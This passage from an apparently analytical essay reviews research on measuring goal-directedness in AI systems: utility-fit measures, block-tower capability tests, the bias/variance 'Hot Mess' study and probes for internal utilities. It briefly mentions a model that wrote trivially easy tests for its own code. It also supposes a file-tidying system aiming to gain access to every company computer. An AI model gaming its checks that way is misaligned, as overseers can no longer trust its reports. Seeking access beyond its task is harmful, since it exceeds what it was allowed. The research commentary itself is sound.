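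They tried the measure on an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff in a strong wind. As expected, the agent's score fell when they made its actions more random. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for reaching the goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fit a utility function that rewarded only those squares.

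The measure similarly has difficulty telling means from ends. Suppose the file-tidying system affects next year's profits only through which files survive this week. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system will then seem at least as goal-directed towards the files as towards the profits. People looking for long-term goals therefore don't have to wait a year for signs of one, but they also can't tell from the measure whether the files are the system's final goal or a means to something else.

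For the same reason, the measure can't distinguish the outcome rule from the action rule. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that does whatever its trainer would rate highest will get the same score when the trainer approves of finding cheese. To tell them apart, we would have to test them in a situation where the trainer disapproves of taking the cheese.

The score also reflects only the situations in which someone has observed the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early decision leads them to different parts of the world. Calculating the score may take too much computation in realistic settings. It also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but not in a real company.

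### Whether models use the abilities they have

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may fail to reach the cheese however much it wants it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

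Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were given simple jobs with simulated blocks. In one, the model had to choose two blocks from up to five and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves that error.

To estimate a model's capability, the researchers asked it only to measure blocks and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated a builder that made the same mistakes but always chose the two blocks it had measured as tallest. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's average 17 cm and the model's average 16.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

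Most models scored below 1, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then built a poor tower without doing so. Measuring somewhat less would be reasonable, because a builder needs to know which blocks are tallest but not their exact heights. But most of the models cut back so much that they built worse towers.

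Goal-directedness was different from success. In a harder job, the simulation sometimes changed the model's actions at random or distracted it with text from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower as instructed, but lost this advantage when it also had to plan the tower. The models ranked similarly across all the jobs, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable property of them.

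Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested also wrote better when told to try hard. Both experiments suggest that language models often perform below their ability unless a prompt asks for more effort.

The test accounts only for the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a perfect maximiser whose utility depended on both height and brevity might stop measuring at the same point as these models did. So a low score could mean that a model pursues its goal weakly, or that it has a competing goal. The tested models are also old now. Everitt and colleagues couldn't systematically test the reasoning models of early 2025, because those models kept inventing the simulation's replies.

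A high score is also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with bad aims may do its assigned work well because this helps it pursue those aims.

### Which goal, exactly?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections involve odd cases. For instance, if a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way the mouse moves, random movement is as good a way of reaching the black hole as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure can mostly handle such cases, since they prove that it gives a system a score of zero for any goal the system can't affect.

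It is harder to tell how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food right now, and it would run to the cheese in each case. We could replace the cheese with bread and see what the mouse does, but we would then have to ask whether it wants any bread or only fresh bread. The agent beside the cliff was a mild example of this problem, because its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one its designers intended.

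They also object that existing measures treat a system as though it were alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff. To interpret that move, we need to know what the first mouse expects the second to do, which depends on what the second expects of the first. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't a property of the system itself. This seems right, but scores can still be informative. A model's usefulness depends partly on what we want it for, but the model can still be wrong about the system. If "the mouse wants any cheese" correctly predicts what a mouse will do in ten new mazes and "the mouse wants this piece" doesn't, we have learned something about the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful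 tools if researchers are open about their assumptions.

Their objection does matter for the idea of a single global goal. The number of goals someone finds in a system depends on how broadly they describe them, and a broad enough description, such as "being helpful", almost always yields just one. A claim that a system has one goal is therefore worth little unless it comes with predictions about new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems interact in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are.

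### Consistent errors and scattered errors

If a system pursues a wrong goal, its mistakes should have a pattern. If it is a loose collection of habits, they may go in all directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the file-tidying system should wait 8 days before deleting a file. If it always waits 4 days, its average squared error is 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it waits 4 days half the time and 12 days the other half, its average squared error is still 16. But its average wait is now the correct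 8 days, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues applied related measures to science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. For the programming problems, they looked at which automatic checks each attempt passed.

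The longer models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered answers. A model might reason for longer on a particular attempt because it is already unsure. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. That result fits this explanation better than the idea that longer reasoning causes the scatter.

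Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A less consistent model can still have less error overall. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 4, and a large one might have 2 and 3. The large model has less of both, but its error-incoherence is 60% compared with 33%, because its squared bias fell proportionally more than its variance.

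The same thing happened when Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks aimed at the right point much more accurately, but their paths remained relatively erratic. The networks seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They add the theoretical argument that only a tiny share of all possible systems optimise any fixed quantity. This is true but not very informative, because only a tiny share of possible systems write grammatical English, and training easily produces those. They also make the more modest point that training a system to be an optimiser may be no easier than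 giving it other properties.

Wrong goals were also unlikely to appear in their experiments, because nearly all of the tasks had a clear right answer and the researchers believe that the training objectives matched what people wanted from these tasks. They warn that when the objectives are wrong, the resulting bias, or consistent error, could come to dominate as models improve. The model in the MONA experiments that learned to write trivially easy tests for its own code made this kind of error.

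A system with a constant goal can also produce scattered results. Suppose the file-tidying system always has the goal of gaining access to every computer in the company, but tries a different method each time and usually fails. A researcher who recorded only the outcome of each attempt would find a lot of variance.

These findings need not conflict with those of Mazeika and Wang and their colleagues, who found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. A model can rank outcomes consistently when it only has to write one letter, and still behave erratically over a hundred steps, since small deviations add up unless something corrects them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduces the variance in proportion to their number, so averaging four answers would reduce a variance of 16 to 4. A system acting in the world usually can't do this, because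 actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged. It could make a backup or check its work, though, and a system that reliably did so would be harder to describe as incoherent.

### Evidence from inside

Tests of behaviour do not show whether a model represents anything like a utility internally. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a representation with *linear probes*, simple formulas used to predict a quantity from the activity inside a network. They fitted utilities to a model's choices, then used probes to predict the utility of each outcome from the model's activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

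This shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information to make choices. A network trained to predict human writing would make better predictions if it represented how good or bad people think things are, even if it had no preferences itself. The probes could be detecting that representation.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried and failed to identify networks' goals from their weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, each of which involved sorting data points into two groups. They then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, with no recognisable pattern in common. But sorting data points is hardly a goal, and weights are much harder to interpret than a network's activity.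 The result is a good reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every network, but it doesn't show that researchers can't find one in a particular network.

A system might also steer towards a result without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, whatever its purpose. The file-tidying system could similarly keep track of having checked three folders out of five, and finish the job reliably, without representing why the job is worth doing. Someone searching the system for a utility function would find none, even though it would be hard to distract from the job.

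To find out whether a stored value controls behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes something close to such a test. The researchers read a signal related to utility directly from the computations of open models, and concluded that language models broadly behave like agents with stable preferences. They then trained one model to follow a utility function with a chosen risk tolerance, and its choices matched the target very precisely.

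This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use expected utility as a design principle, because it shows that ordinary training can make a model's choices follow an explicitly written utility function. It is weaker evidence about what models are like before such training. It also doesn't establish whether the model would apply the same tolerance for risk when deciding which files to delete, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that it would.
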